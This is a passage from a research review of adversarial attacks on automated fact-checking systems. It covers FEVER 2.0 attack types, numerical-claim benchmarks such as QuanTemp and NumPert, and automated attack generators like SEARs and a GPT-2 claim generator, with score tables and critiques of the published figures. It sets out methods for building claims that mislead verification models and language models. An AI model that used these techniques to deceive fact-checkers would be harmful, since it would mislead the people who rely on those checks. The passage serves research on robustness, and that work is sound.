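On the 38 valid SubsetNum claims that Thorne and colleagues scored, the systems had a FEVER score of 0% and a label accuracy of 16.12% (49 of 304 answers).

Missing evidence, such as the sentence about the middle region, would be enough to explain the score of zero. A system might also have found a different proof. For example, Huelva is part of Andalusia, which is also smaller than Madhya Pradesh, but a system that cited the sentence giving Andalusia's area would have scored zero unless the team had recorded it as an alternative.

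Label accuracy is a better guide to the verdicts, and it was only 16.12%. None of the claims was NOT ENOUGH INFO, so always answering SUPPORTED would have been right about half the time. The systems probably answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to most of the claims, as Kim and Allan had expected. If their other answers were no better than random guesses between SUPPORTED and REFUTED, they chose those two labels only about a third of the time. The published results don't break down the answers by label, so this can't be confirmed.

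NOT ENOUGH INFO is a sensible answer from a system that has found only two of the three sentences. Thorne and colleagues take the attack as evidence that systems are limited both in reasoning and in combining knowledge. The scores are better evidence of the limit in combining knowledge, because a system that hasn't found Huelva's area can't make a useful comparison. Testing the reasoning separately would have required giving the systems all three sentences.

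Most people would reject the Nerva claim without looking anything up, since a town is obviously smaller than an Indian state. A current language model could do the same. SubsetNum would then still test whether the model can find the required evidence, but the verdict would show little about whether the model had followed the inference.

### Five claims on seven systems

The table shows the five claims that Kim and Allan tried on the test server, the evidence they had in mind, and which of the seven systems labelled each claim correctly.

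| Claim | Label | Evidence | Systems with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was the first US president born in America | REFUTED | Bill Clinton, an earlier president, was born in Arkansas | Athene, UCLMR, baseline |
| Indonesia has a larger population than the town of Abu Al-Khaseeb | SUPPORTED | Indonesia has over 261 million people; the town is in Iraq, which has 37 million | UNC, GPLSI, baseline |
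| More than 10 people have walked on the moon | SUPPORTED | Twelve astronauts walked on it | Athene, GPLSI, baseline |
| Borneo is larger than Crete | SUPPORTED | Borneo is the world's third-largest island and Crete the 88th | UNC, GPLSI |
| Apollo astronauts did not walk on the Moon | REFUTED | Twelve of them did | Athene, UCLMR, baseline |

The systems gave the correct label in 14 of 35 answers (40%), while random guessing among the three labels would give about 12. Of those 14 answers, only UNC's about Borneo also included the recorded evidence.

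Even the 14 correct labels may not reflect much understanding. GPLSI was right on all three SUPPORTED claims and wrong on both REFUTED ones, as it would have been if it had always answered SUPPORTED. UCLMR's results are what it would have got by always answering REFUTED. Papelo and the Columbia system got every label wrong, which would happen if they always answered NOT ENOUGH INFO. The paper reports only whether each answer was right or wrong, so other explanations are possible, but these four of the seven systems could have produced their results without processing the claims. The baseline got the most labels right, with four, although it was by far the weakest system in the contest.

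The moon claim gives a minimum instead of an exact count, so a system has to recognise that "twelve" satisfies "more than 10". It also names no astronaut or mission to search for. The evidence for the Borneo claim gives ranks instead of areas, so the larger island has the smaller number. Kim and Allan also suspected that the word "largest" would cause errors, because it appears in the descriptions of both islands. Five claims are too few to determine which of these difficulties mattered. The final submission included ten more claims that imply a count through words such as "last", but the organisers published no separate score for them.

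### Numbers in real claims

*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 15,514 numerical claims that people actually made and that 45 fact-checking organisations investigated. About 58% of the claims are labelled False, 19% True and 23% Conflicting, meaning that they are partly right or have conflicting evidence. The dataset also includes 423,320 passages from the web, but none from fact-checking sites, so that a system can't simply find the published verdict.

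In one of these claims, the number is correct but the conclusion is wrong. The claim is that American families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more under a Republican tax plan. In the evidence, $794 is the average increase for just 8 million households earning up to $86,100. Nearly 122 million households were in the bottom three fifths by income, and only 6.5% of them faced an increase. A system that looks for matching figures will accept the claim. It has to identify which households the average covers to reject it.

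V and colleagues trained a version of the language model RoBERTa on these claims and tested it with evidence from three sources: a search using the claim itself, a search using questions about the claim's parts, and the fact-checkers' written explanation. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Source of evidence | Statistics | Times and dates | Ranges | Comparisons | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
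| Search with the claim | 49.55 | 60.29 | 48.84 | 40.72 | 52.48 |
| Search with questions | 53.34 | 61.46 | 56.02 | 53.59 | 57.12 |
| Fact-checkers' explanation | 60.87 | 66.63 | 58.35 | 60.74 | 62.85 |

The system scored lowest on comparisons when it searched with the claim alone, but its score on them rose 20 points when it received the fact-checkers' explanation. As with SubsetNum, much of the difficulty was in finding evidence, in this case for both sides of the comparison. For example, a system needs a figure from each of two agencies to check whether one recorded 20 times as many vaccine reactions as the other. The scores by type are approximate because a program sorted the claims, and reviewers agreed with its choice for only 199 of 250.

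The model scored just 62.85 even when given an explanation written by the person who had checked the claim, so retrieval wasn't the only obstacle. The best result with searched evidence was 58.32, from a RoBERTa model previously trained on questions about financial reports. GPT-3.5 scored 47.00 and GPT-4 scored 36.50 with a few solved examples and no further training. Both models are now obsolete, but the dataset remains in use. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, released a successor that identifies the relevant evidence for each claim, which makes it easier to tell whether an error came from the search or the judgement.

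The annual CheckThat! contest covered the same problem in 2025. According to *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), one team's account of its entry, each claim contained a quantity or a time expression and came with the 100 passages that a keyword search ranked highest. Systems had to label each claim True, False or Conflicting, which meant finding useful evidence in a large amount of loosely related text.

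The organisers changed the task for 2026. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes training material that includes 20 attempts by GPT-4o-mini to reason about each claim. Entrants train a second model to rank such attempts by how well they lead to the correct verdict, then take the verdict from the highest-ranked ones. This could help if a language model reasons correctly about a number only some of the time, but not if all 20 attempts contain the same mistake. The data include 3,260 Arabic and 2,808 Spanish claims as well as English ones.

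### Changing the figures

A more direct test of how a model handles numbers is to change one and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) did this with QuanTemp claims, leaving out those labelled Conflicting. They used programs to make six kinds of edit, then checked the results by hand. The models received the evidence without the fact-checker's summary and had to answer true or false. In a 2026 follow-up, Aarnes and Setty tested GPT-5.4 Pro on nearly the same set of claims.

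The table covers true claims that were edited to try to make them false. It shows the percentage of these edited claims that each model correctly rejected when given instructions but no examples.

| Edit | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number in words | "12" → "fifteen" | 73.2 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| Wrong rounded number | "1,025 dollars" → "about 1200 dollars" | 88.8 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
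| Wrong range | "25 percent" → "between 30 and 40 percent" | 91.5 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Random number | "100,000" → "423,823" | 90.6 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Minus sign added | "4%" → "-4%" | 47.1 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Number hidden | "3.5%" → "####" | 19.3 | 19.7 | 17.0 |

Hidden numbers and minus signs caused by far the most errors, but they are questionable tests of numerical skill. A claim with its number hidden is incomplete rather than clearly false, and under FEVER's rules an annotator would probably reject it or label it NOT ENOUGH INFO. The models tended to fill in the missing number from the evidence and then accept the claim. They often dismissed the minus sign as a typing error, as many human readers would. GPT-5.4 Pro's published average over all six edits is 74.0%, but it is about 90% without these two edits.

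Wrong numbers written as words fooled the models more often than the other three changes, perhaps because the models had to match words to digits. The size of the change could also explain it. According to the appendix of the 2025 paper, the program raised these numbers by 10% before writing them out, although some of the printed examples show larger changes. For rounded numbers, it multiplied the original by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5. A model that tolerates small discrepancies would therefore miss more of the wrong numbers written as words. In one case, a model treated the difference between $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor.

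The right amount of numerical tolerance depends on the claim. A politician who rounds $1,025 to "about $1,000" hasn't misled anyone, and a fact-checker that demanded an exact match would reject many true statements. Aarnes and Setty tested for this by editing true claims in ways that kept them true. GPT-4o accepted 80.0% of the original claims but only 55.3% after a correct range replaced the exact figure. GPT-5.4 Pro didn't have this problem, accepting 78.1% of the originals and 82.4% of those with a range. It still rejected about a fifth of true claims in either form, so some of its success with false claims may come from a tendency to reject claims in general. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro were within two points of each other on all four of the fairer edits in the table.

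Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote an average of 876 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning when it was wrong and 397 when it was right. Harder claims may have prompted more reasoning, but Aarnes and Setty also describe cases in which a model abandoned a simple comparison as it reasoned. One of their examples is doubtful, because the claim they treat as false seems to be true as printed. The claim is that young people took more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities, and the evidence gives 1.1 million and 2.5 million.

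The follow-up also tested changes to the evidence, using 5,227 pairs of sentences from VitaminC. The sentences in each pair differ only in a number, and one supports the claim while the other contradicts it. The small model Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict on both sentences for 84.3% of the pairs, but only 54.5% after training on the edited QuanTemp claims. It had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, so it wrongly accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million".

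Neither experiment includes unit conversions, such as miles to kilometres. Aarnes and Setty warn that their results may not apply to unit conversion or to numbers in tables.

### Calculators and code

A calculator or a short program can compare 24.9 with 25 perfectly, so giving models such a tool might prevent these errors. Du, Hong and colleagues tested this on claims about tables in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026). The models answered immediately, reasoned in writing, queried the table in the database language SQL, or wrote Python code. The table below gives GPT-4o's label accuracy in per cent with the original instructions.

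| Method | TabFact (Wikipedia) | MMSci (science) | SciTab (computer science) | PubHealthTab (public health) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 73.2 | 82.1 | 65.0 | 90.6 |
| Written reasoning | 87.8 | 87.7 | 69.2 | 87.8 |
| SQL | 90.0 | 89.5 | 64.1 | 88.3 |
| Python | 90.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 | 87.2 |

On TabFact, written reasoning improved accuracy by nearly 15 points, and code added only about two more. On SciTab, both kinds of code did worse than written reasoning. Similarly, the open model Qwen3-32B was 1.4 points more accurate with Python than with written reasoning on TabFact, but 8.4 points less accurate on SciTab.

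The models used the tools badly, which was part of the problem. Qwen3-32B called the SQL tool for 90% of SciTab claims, but the execution success rate was only 42%. After an automatic procedure rewrote the prompt, accuracy with Python on SciTab rose from 58.0% to 69.2%, slightly above the best result for written reasoning. The same procedure improved the SQL version and cut its tool use to 35.4% of claims, so some of the original calls were probably unnecessary.

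Many of the remaining errors had little to do with calculation. The team examined 20 mistakes that Qwen3-32B made on SciTab while using Python, and traced 14 at least partly to the data. Some claims used undefined terms such as "significance", some needed information missing from the table, and some had the wrong label. Six of the mistakes involved faulty code, and three involved faulty reasoning. The Python code also made some comparisons too strict or left out relevant rows. When reasoning in text, the model sometimes took a lower error rate to mean worse performance. A calculator would not correct that mistake, because comparing two numbers does not show whether lower is better.

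More elaborate systems do get high scores on TabFact. *RePanda* (2025) trained a small model to turn each claim into a query that a program could run, and reached 84.09%. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) used several language-model agents to explore databases and gather evidence, and reached 94.3%, 5.6 points above the previous best.

But most tables in such tests are small enough for a model to read in full. Official statistics often aren't, so *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) uses 53,368 claims built from 80 large databases. The database behind a claim has 4.6 million records on average, too many for a model to read, so the model has to write code. One claim names the five Californian cities with the lowest school enrolment. To check it, a system must find the right tables, total the enrolment for each city and sort the results. More than half of the 30 models tested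 scored below 55%.

The models also had difficulty recognising when a database couldn't settle a claim. One example is the claim that Emigrant Gap, one of those five cities, has the most nurturing learning environment of four named places. A program could rank the cities by any of the database's many figures about schools, but none of those rankings would show which environment was the most nurturing.

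## How do attacks exploit the search for evidence and small turns of wording?

SubsetNum was hard partly because its claims left out the region name needed to search for evidence. Other attacks involve no arithmetic but also make the evidence hard to find, by omitting a name, using an unfamiliar one, or using one that several people share. In another group of claims, the relevant sentence is easy to find, but the verdict depends on a phrase that a system may misread. Most of these attacks consist of ten claims or fewer, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

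### Missing and unfamiliar names

Systems in the first FEVER contest could find most evidence by searching for the words in the claim. Kim and Allan designed the EntityLess attack so that those words would be little help. One example is the claim that no university has more than five alumni who became U.S. presidents, which doesn't name Harvard, the counterexample. They expected systems to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. Seven of the ten EntityLess claims are REFUTED, perhaps because one counterexample disproves a claim about all universities, while proving it would take evidence about every one.

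EntityLinking claims use a different name from the one in the evidence. Kim and Allan looked for Wikipedia sentences that introduce two names for something fairly obscure, then took another sentence about the same thing and replaced one name with the other. One result is "Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer." The claim is SUPPORTED because Wikipedia lists the barasingha among the reserve's animals, and another sentence gives "swamp deer" as its alternative name. Kim and Allan expected neural networks to recognise common alternative names from their training text but to miss rare ones.

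This example tests inference more than search. The claim includes the reserve's name, and both sentences are on the reserve's page and share words with the claim. A system could retrieve both sentences and still fail to connect them.

Claims written to fool people rather than machines can also defeat a search for evidence. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SUCEA*, tested 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset from a game in which players tried to fool each other. One claim calls *Sons and Lovers* its author's third novel without naming D. H. Lawrence. A keyword search of Wikipedia returned gold evidence in its first ten results for only 23.5% of the claims. A search that compares the meanings of texts did so for 47.5%.

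The SUCEA method has a language model split the claim into parts, search for each, and rewrite the parts using names and phrases from the results before searching again. With Llama 3.1 70B and the meaning-based search, it raised verdict accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% on claims with two possible labels. The model may correct a factual error while rewriting, which could hide the falsehood being checked, so SUCEA uses the rewritten parts only for searching and judges the original claim.

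Automated attacks exploit search too, and Ou and colleagues treat misleading the search engine as a separate class of attack.

### People who share a name

The Columbia team wrote 46 claims about people and things with ambiguous names. It took FEVER claims whose subjects led to a Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists articles with similar titles, and wrote new claims about another entry on the list. One of these, "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist," is SUPPORTED because it describes the general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, who has the same name as the American actress.

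All 46 claims are SUPPORTED, so a program that always answered SUPPORTED would have labelled every one correctly. The team may have avoided REFUTED claims because they are difficult to write for an ambiguous name. Such a claim would have to be false of everyone with that name.

According to Hidey and colleagues, the eight systems failed on an average of 50% of the claims with ambiguous names, the lowest failure rate for any of the team's attacks on claims that needed evidence. They failed on about 42% of ordinary FEVER claims, so ambiguous names seem to have added little difficulty, although the comparison is inexact because the ordinary claims include all three labels.

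The Columbia team's own contest system failed mainly at retrieval. Its results on the released half of the claims correspond to 24 claims. It found complete evidence for 15 of them and mislabelled only one of those.

A claim can also combine an unfamiliar name with an ambiguous title, as in "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant." Grant is the singer Lana Del Rey. The contest system returned the page called "Honeymoon" instead of the one about her album.

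### One phrase that decides the verdict

Kim and Allan's Controversy attack uses passages in which one sentence reports something and the next declares it false. One example is the claim "September Dossier revealed the fact that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme." Wikipedia says that the dossier, a British government document from 2002, alleged this, and then that all its allegations have proved false. The claim is REFUTED because it says "revealed the fact that"; with "alleged that" instead, it would have been true. A system that finds the first sentence and checks only for matching words is likely to answer SUPPORTED.

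The team had tried a similar trap on the test server with the claim that Apollo astronauts did not walk on the Moon. Wikipedia's page on Moon landing conspiracy theories has a sentence reporting the theorists' belief in almost the same words, so a search that favours close matches could return that sentence as evidence for the claim.

FiniteSet relies on words such as "last". If someone was the ninth and last person to do something, nine people did it and nobody did it later. The paper's example is "Since 1960, no person was executed for his crime in Republic of Ireland." According to the evidence, Michael Manning was the last person executed there, in 1954. The claim should therefore be SUPPORTED, but the paper labels it REFUTED. If the submitted claim had the same label, a system that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong.

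In the NotClear attack, the claim asserts something that Wikipedia describes as uncertain. An example is "In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem." Wikipedia says he stated the theorem that year but that it is not clear whether he had a proof. The team chose NOT ENOUGH INFO as the label but expected systems to answer SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

### The Samsung team's hand-written claims

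The Samsung team wrote 51 of its 155 claims by hand, mainly because its text generator had produced so few true ones. Niewiński and colleagues list several tricks:

- **Double negation.** One claim begins "It is not true that one can falsely say" and continues with a statement about the double negation theorem. The two negatives cancel out, so the claim just says what the theorem states.
- **Word senses.** "There is a fashion house with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name" presumably refers to Dolce & Gabbana, since *dolce* is Italian for "sweet". Like an EntityLess claim, it doesn't give the name that a search needs.
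- **Borrowed phrasing.** The team reworded a fact using phrases from unrelated Wikipedia articles, which could draw a search towards the wrong pages.

Other claims compare places or require a calculation. One is that the village of Łączka is not as close to the Polish town of Siedlce as Żuków is.

The borrowed phrasing is the only one of these tricks for which Thorne and colleagues published separate results. It reduced the FEVER scores of all eight systems to zero. The effects of the double negations and word senses are unknown.

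### What the annotators accepted

Kim and Allan report the annotators' decisions on 101 of their claims. The acceptance rates printed in their paper don't match the counts beside them, so the table gives both the printed rates and the rates calculated from the counts.

| Attack | Claims submitted | Claims checked | Accepted | Wrong label | Only ungrammatical | Calculated rate | Printed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
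| EntityLess | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EntityLinking | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| SubsetNum | 100 | 47 | 36 | 4 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Controversy | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| NotClear | 34 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| FiniteSet | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Balancing claims | 30 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The printed column contains the right seven numbers, but five are in the wrong rows. As a result, FiniteSet appears to have the highest acceptance rate of the attacks, although the annotators accepted only one of its five claims.

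Too few claims were accepted to show how well most of these attacks worked. Of the 66 claims the organisers accepted from the team, 38 were SubsetNum and 18 were in a general NOT ENOUGH INFO group, leaving ten for all the other types. The team's overall score implies 166 successful answers from the eight systems. About 110 were in the NOT ENOUGH INFO group, and none were on valid SubsetNum claims. The other 56 could have been on any of the ten remaining valid claims or the 36 rejected ones, so the average score on those ten could be anywhere from zero to 70%. Kim and Allan conclude that the systems failed totally on their attacks, but the published figures show this only for SubsetNum.

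### What does NOT ENOUGH INFO mean?

The annotators rejected 85% of the NotClear claims, including the one about Droz-Farny, because they disagreed with the label NOT ENOUGH INFO. The label seems to fit, since the question is described as unclear on the page. But the annotators may have decided that the page contradicts a flat claim that Droz-Farny proved the theorem, or they may have found better evidence on another page. Kim and Allan don't know which explanation is right.

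Some newer systems define the boundary explicitly. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs the checking model to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. The Droz-Farny claim would not count as refuted under this rule, because he might have had a proof. The paper warns that without such a rule, a model may treat missing evidence as evidence against a claim.

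A strict standard can conflict with a dataset's labels. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B on claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0. One claim described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, but the evidence described it as science fiction. The model answered NOT ENOUGH INFO, while the dataset's label was REFUTED. FEVER's guideline about Shakira arguably supports the model's answer, since a film can belong to two genres.

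Usmanova and colleagues found the same uncertainty in other datasets. They had two Claude models review 40 wrong verdicts, and both attributed 38% of them to annotation mistakes or debatable labels. Two of the datasets have a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which could cover some disputed claims, but no system had an F1 score above 22 out of 100 for that label.

### FEVER 2.0 claims on a 2026 model

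Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the Qwen model on 714 claims they had not used to develop their system, searching all of FEVER's copy of Wikipedia by a combination of keywords and meaning. The table gives label accuracy in per cent. The middle row is calculated from the other two rows and the number of claims with each label.

| Claims | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 63.4 | 52.4 |
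| SUPPORTED and REFUTED | 86.1 | 62.3 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 18.1 | 32.5 |

The attack claims were still much harder when there was evidence to find. On SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, the model was about 24 points less accurate on FEVER 2.0 than on FEVER. The gap over all claims is 11 points because the model did better on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims in FEVER 2.0 than in FEVER. Retrieval probably explains some of the difference, since the search found complete gold evidence for 75% of the claims that needed it in FEVER and about 60% in FEVER 2.0. The model also ran out of space before finishing its answer on 33 of the 498 FEVER 2.0 claims, which count as errors.

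The 2019 systems often chose NOT ENOUGH INFO when they couldn't find evidence, but this model tended to give a definite verdict on claims with that label in the dataset. In an earlier test on 93 other FEVER 2.0 claims, it labelled 25 of 31 NOT ENOUGH INFO claims correctly when it could search only 52 passages, but just eight when it could search all of Wikipedia. The extra pages may have misled it or contained evidence that the annotators had missed. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether its definite verdicts were justified.

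Small changes in wording also caused errors after the search had succeeded. Two FEVER 2.0 claims said that someone "started living" at a certain time or place, meaning that they were born then or there. The model treated the phrase as ambiguous and answered NOT ENOUGH INFO. A FEVER claim said that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly stated that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict was SUPPORTED. An automatic check detected the contradiction and changed the answer to NOT ENOUGH INFO, which was also wrong.

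The problem extends beyond one small model. When the team gave ten models the same evidence, eight sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of every passage they were confident about.

### How much better evidence helps on ordinary claims

The August 2026 study by Usmanova and colleagues shows how much poor evidence can affect verdicts even without an attack. The team compared nine models on ordinary claims from four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER, which pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages. They left out FEVER because it was too large for their computing budget. The models were a random guesser, two statistical classifiers, two smaller neural networks trained on the datasets, the language models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest.

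When gold evidence replaced the evidence from a keyword search in one experiment, verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points for the two Llama models, the only models with published gains. The table shows these gains alongside each model's accuracy in per cent with no evidence and with searched evidence.

| Model and evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
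| Llama 8B, no evidence | 31.0 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 8B, searched evidence | 52.6 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 8B, gain from gold evidence | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 70B, no evidence | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 70B, searched evidence | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 70B, gain from gold evidence | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The SciFact results support this, since searched evidence barely helped but gold evidence added 18 or 19 points. The ClimateCheck results are less clear. Searched evidence lowered both models' accuracy by about 20 points or more, and even with the gains from gold evidence, they would be less accurate than with no evidence, so better retrieval would not be enough. The models also have difficulty using the right evidence, or the labels are partly predictable from the claims.

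The problem that Kim and Allan created with "swamp deer" occurs naturally in ClimateCheck, where social media posts and scientific abstracts often use different words for the same thing. On average, a claim and its gold evidence share 4.7% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 12.2% in ClimateFEVER. SciFact has milder cases, such as a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth when the abstract says "suppresses".

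Letting a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, search again raised its score on the 63 AVeriTeC claims from 24 to 30, still far below its 55 with gold evidence. It searched a second time on 16 of those claims. On ClimateCheck, the same option lowered its score from 33 to 31 out of 55.

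## Do hand-designed attacks work better than automated ones?

Hand-designed attacks worked better than automated ones in the most direct comparison, from 2019. Thorne and colleagues applied their 61 hand-written rules and two automated methods to the same 9,999 FEVER claims, then tested six systems on the results. One automated method caused slightly more errors than the hand-written rules, but most of the claims it generated were invalid. Most later attacks combine human and machine work, so it also matters which part people do.

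### The 2019 comparison

One of the automated methods was SEARs, short for "semantically equivalent adversarial rules". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, designed it to learn rewriting rules from a model's errors. It works in five steps:

1. Translation models turn each sentence into another language and back, which produces paraphrases.
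2. The program keeps paraphrases that stay close to the original meaning but change the model's answer.
3. It turns each one into several possible rules. If the answer changes when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the rule might replace "What" everywhere, only before "color", or before any noun.
4. It discards rules that often damage the meaning. Replacing "What" everywhere fails because it produces questions such as "Which is he doing?"
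5. It selects a small set of rules that change many answers, and a person decides which of them to keep.

The program measures how close a paraphrase x′ is to the original sentence x by

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

P(x′ | x) is the probability that translating x there and back produces x′, and P(x | x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. To select the final set of rules, R, the program tries to maximise

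Σ max S(x, r(x)) × flip(x, r(x)), with the sum over sentences x and the maximum over rules r in R.

Here r(x) is the sentence x after rule r rewrites it, and flip is 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Each sentence counts only once, so a rule adds nothing if it changes the model's answer only on sentences where another rule already does.

Thorne and colleagues tried three sets of these rules. One came from Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier work on film reviews. They learned the other two from the errors that UNC, the 2018 winner, made on a sample of 1,000 FEVER claims and on all 9,999. The number of queries to the model grows with the square of the number of claims, so learning took about a day on the sample and more than two months on the full set.

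The second automated method was the WordNet paraphraser described earlier, which swapped in related words and then repaired the grammar by translating each sentence into another language and back. The program scored each result by how probable the translation was. It discarded the top and bottom quarters, because sentences with very high scores often contained repeated words and those with very low scores often had a changed meaning.

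| Method | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, all FEVER claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs, sample of FEVER claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| WordNet paraphraser | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

Every automated method had lower potency than unmodified claims. The SEARs rules often replaced "a" with "the", which could make a claim nonsensical, or deleted "only", which could make a false claim true. The paraphraser chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word and sometimes replaced names with pronouns, which FEVER's guidelines forbid because a search needs the name.

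As described earlier, potency is flawed because it includes errors on invalid claims, but this doesn't change the main result. About 10.5% of the claims from the hand-written rules were invalid. Even if the systems failed on all of those, failures on valid claims would still make up at least 52.7% of all answers. For the paraphraser, that share can't exceed 34%, because only 34% of its claims were valid. SEARs could have matched the hand-written rules only if the systems had given the expected answer to nearly all of its invalid claims.

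SEARs and the hand-written rules did about equal damage to UNC's system, the one SEARs had learned from. UNC's FEVER score was 47.85% on the full set of SEARs claims and 48.85% on the hand-written rules. The hand-written rules did more damage to the other five systems, which averaged 34.4% on them and 41.0% on SEARs. Thorne and colleagues had based their rules on common phrases in the training data, which all six systems shared, and this may be why their attack carried over better to the other systems.

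### Why an earlier study favoured the machine

Ribeiro and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In their experiments on film reviews and questions about images, rules learned by SEARs exposed three to four times as many mistakes as rules written by people, and in much less time.

Human review of the rules may explain part of the difference. Reviewers kept 86.6% of the learned rules for film reviews but only 43.5% of those for questions about images. Thorne and colleagues cite these figures but don't mention any review of the learned rules they used on FEVER. The task also matters, because changing "a" to "the" rarely alters whether a film review is favourable but can change what a factual claim asserts. Thorne and colleagues had also studied the training data closely before writing their own rules.

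In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people and the program were about equally good at finding a damaging paraphrase of an individual sentence, and that the best results came from having people choose from the program's suggestions. Workers had ten attempts to reword a question about an image so that the model's answer changed but the meaning didn't. They succeeded in 34% of 300 trials, the program succeeded in 36%, and people choosing from the program's suggestions succeeded in 45%. For film reviews, the corresponding rates were 25%, 26% and 33%.

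### The generator that won FEVER 2.0

Niewiński and colleagues at Samsung won the attack phase of FEVER 2.0 with an entry built around a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. They gave the model a second input, a list of words to use in the next sentence.

The generator was trained on Wikipedia to predict a sentence and the text that followed it. Its input was the text before the sentence and a list of 20% to 60% of the sentence's words, sometimes with a few irrelevant ones added. It predicted 53% of the word fragments correctly, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-2 trained on the same text without the word lists.

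To write a claim, the program chose a random Wikipedia page and a second page linked from the first page's opening five sentences. It gave the model a mixture of sentences from both pages, some words from the second page's second sentence, and the first page's title as the start of the claim. For example, one pair of pages described Remmina, a remote-desktop program for Linux and similar systems, and RDP, a Microsoft protocol for such connections. The model wrote a claim that began "Remmina is a standalone RDP client for Windows" and then stated that Remmina must run on Linux.

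Filters removed claims that were too short or too long, resembled the first page's opening sentence, or contained numbers missing from that page. The filters couldn't determine whether a claim was true, so the team's two linguists judged that, and they often disagreed. Mixing facts from two pages evidently produced mostly false claims. Of the claims, 72.6% were REFUTED, 13.7% were NOT ENOUGH INFO and 4.3% were SUPPORTED, while the remaining 9.4% contained language errors.

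The team wrote 51 claims by hand, mainly because of this shortage of true ones, and these made up about a third of the winning entry. People had also checked everything the generator contributed.

### Which of the Samsung claims did the damage?

Sources disagree about which part of the entry was most effective. Thorne and colleagues report an average FEVER score of 38.07% on 44 valid generated claims and 0% on nine valid paraphrases. They call the generated claims the team's "other automated submission", which implies that the paraphrases were automated too. Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% score to the generator. But Niewiński and colleagues list paraphrasing among their manual tricks, and they are the best source on how they made their claims. The contest results also list the generator separately, with a nonzero score.

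The published totals suggest that the hand-written claims were much harder than the generated ones. Eight systems each answered 44 valid generated claims and scored 38.07%, or 134 successes in 352 answers. Over all 79 claims in the hidden half of the submission, they failed in 498 of 632 answers, which also leaves 134 successes. They must therefore have failed every time on the other 35 claims. Nine of these were the paraphrases and 12 were claims the organisers had rejected. The other 14 were valid claims of types too rare to appear in the results, presumably the team's other hand-written tricks.

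This calculation also narrows the earlier estimate of the attack's strength to the top of its range. On average, 63.6% of the Samsung team's claims were valid and fooled a system, so the team ranks ahead of the Columbia team even by this stricter count.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the hand-written claims were too hard for the systems. On the paraphrases, the systems often gave the right label but never returned the recorded evidence. One of the team's hand-written examples, "K2 is not the highest mountain in the world", doesn't look especially difficult. If the recorded evidence for some claims was incomplete or unusual, even a good answer to them would have scored zero.

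In the contest, the systems scored lower on several hand-designed attacks than on the generator's claims. These attacks included the Columbia team's date rewrites and multi-hop claims.

### Searching for damaging words

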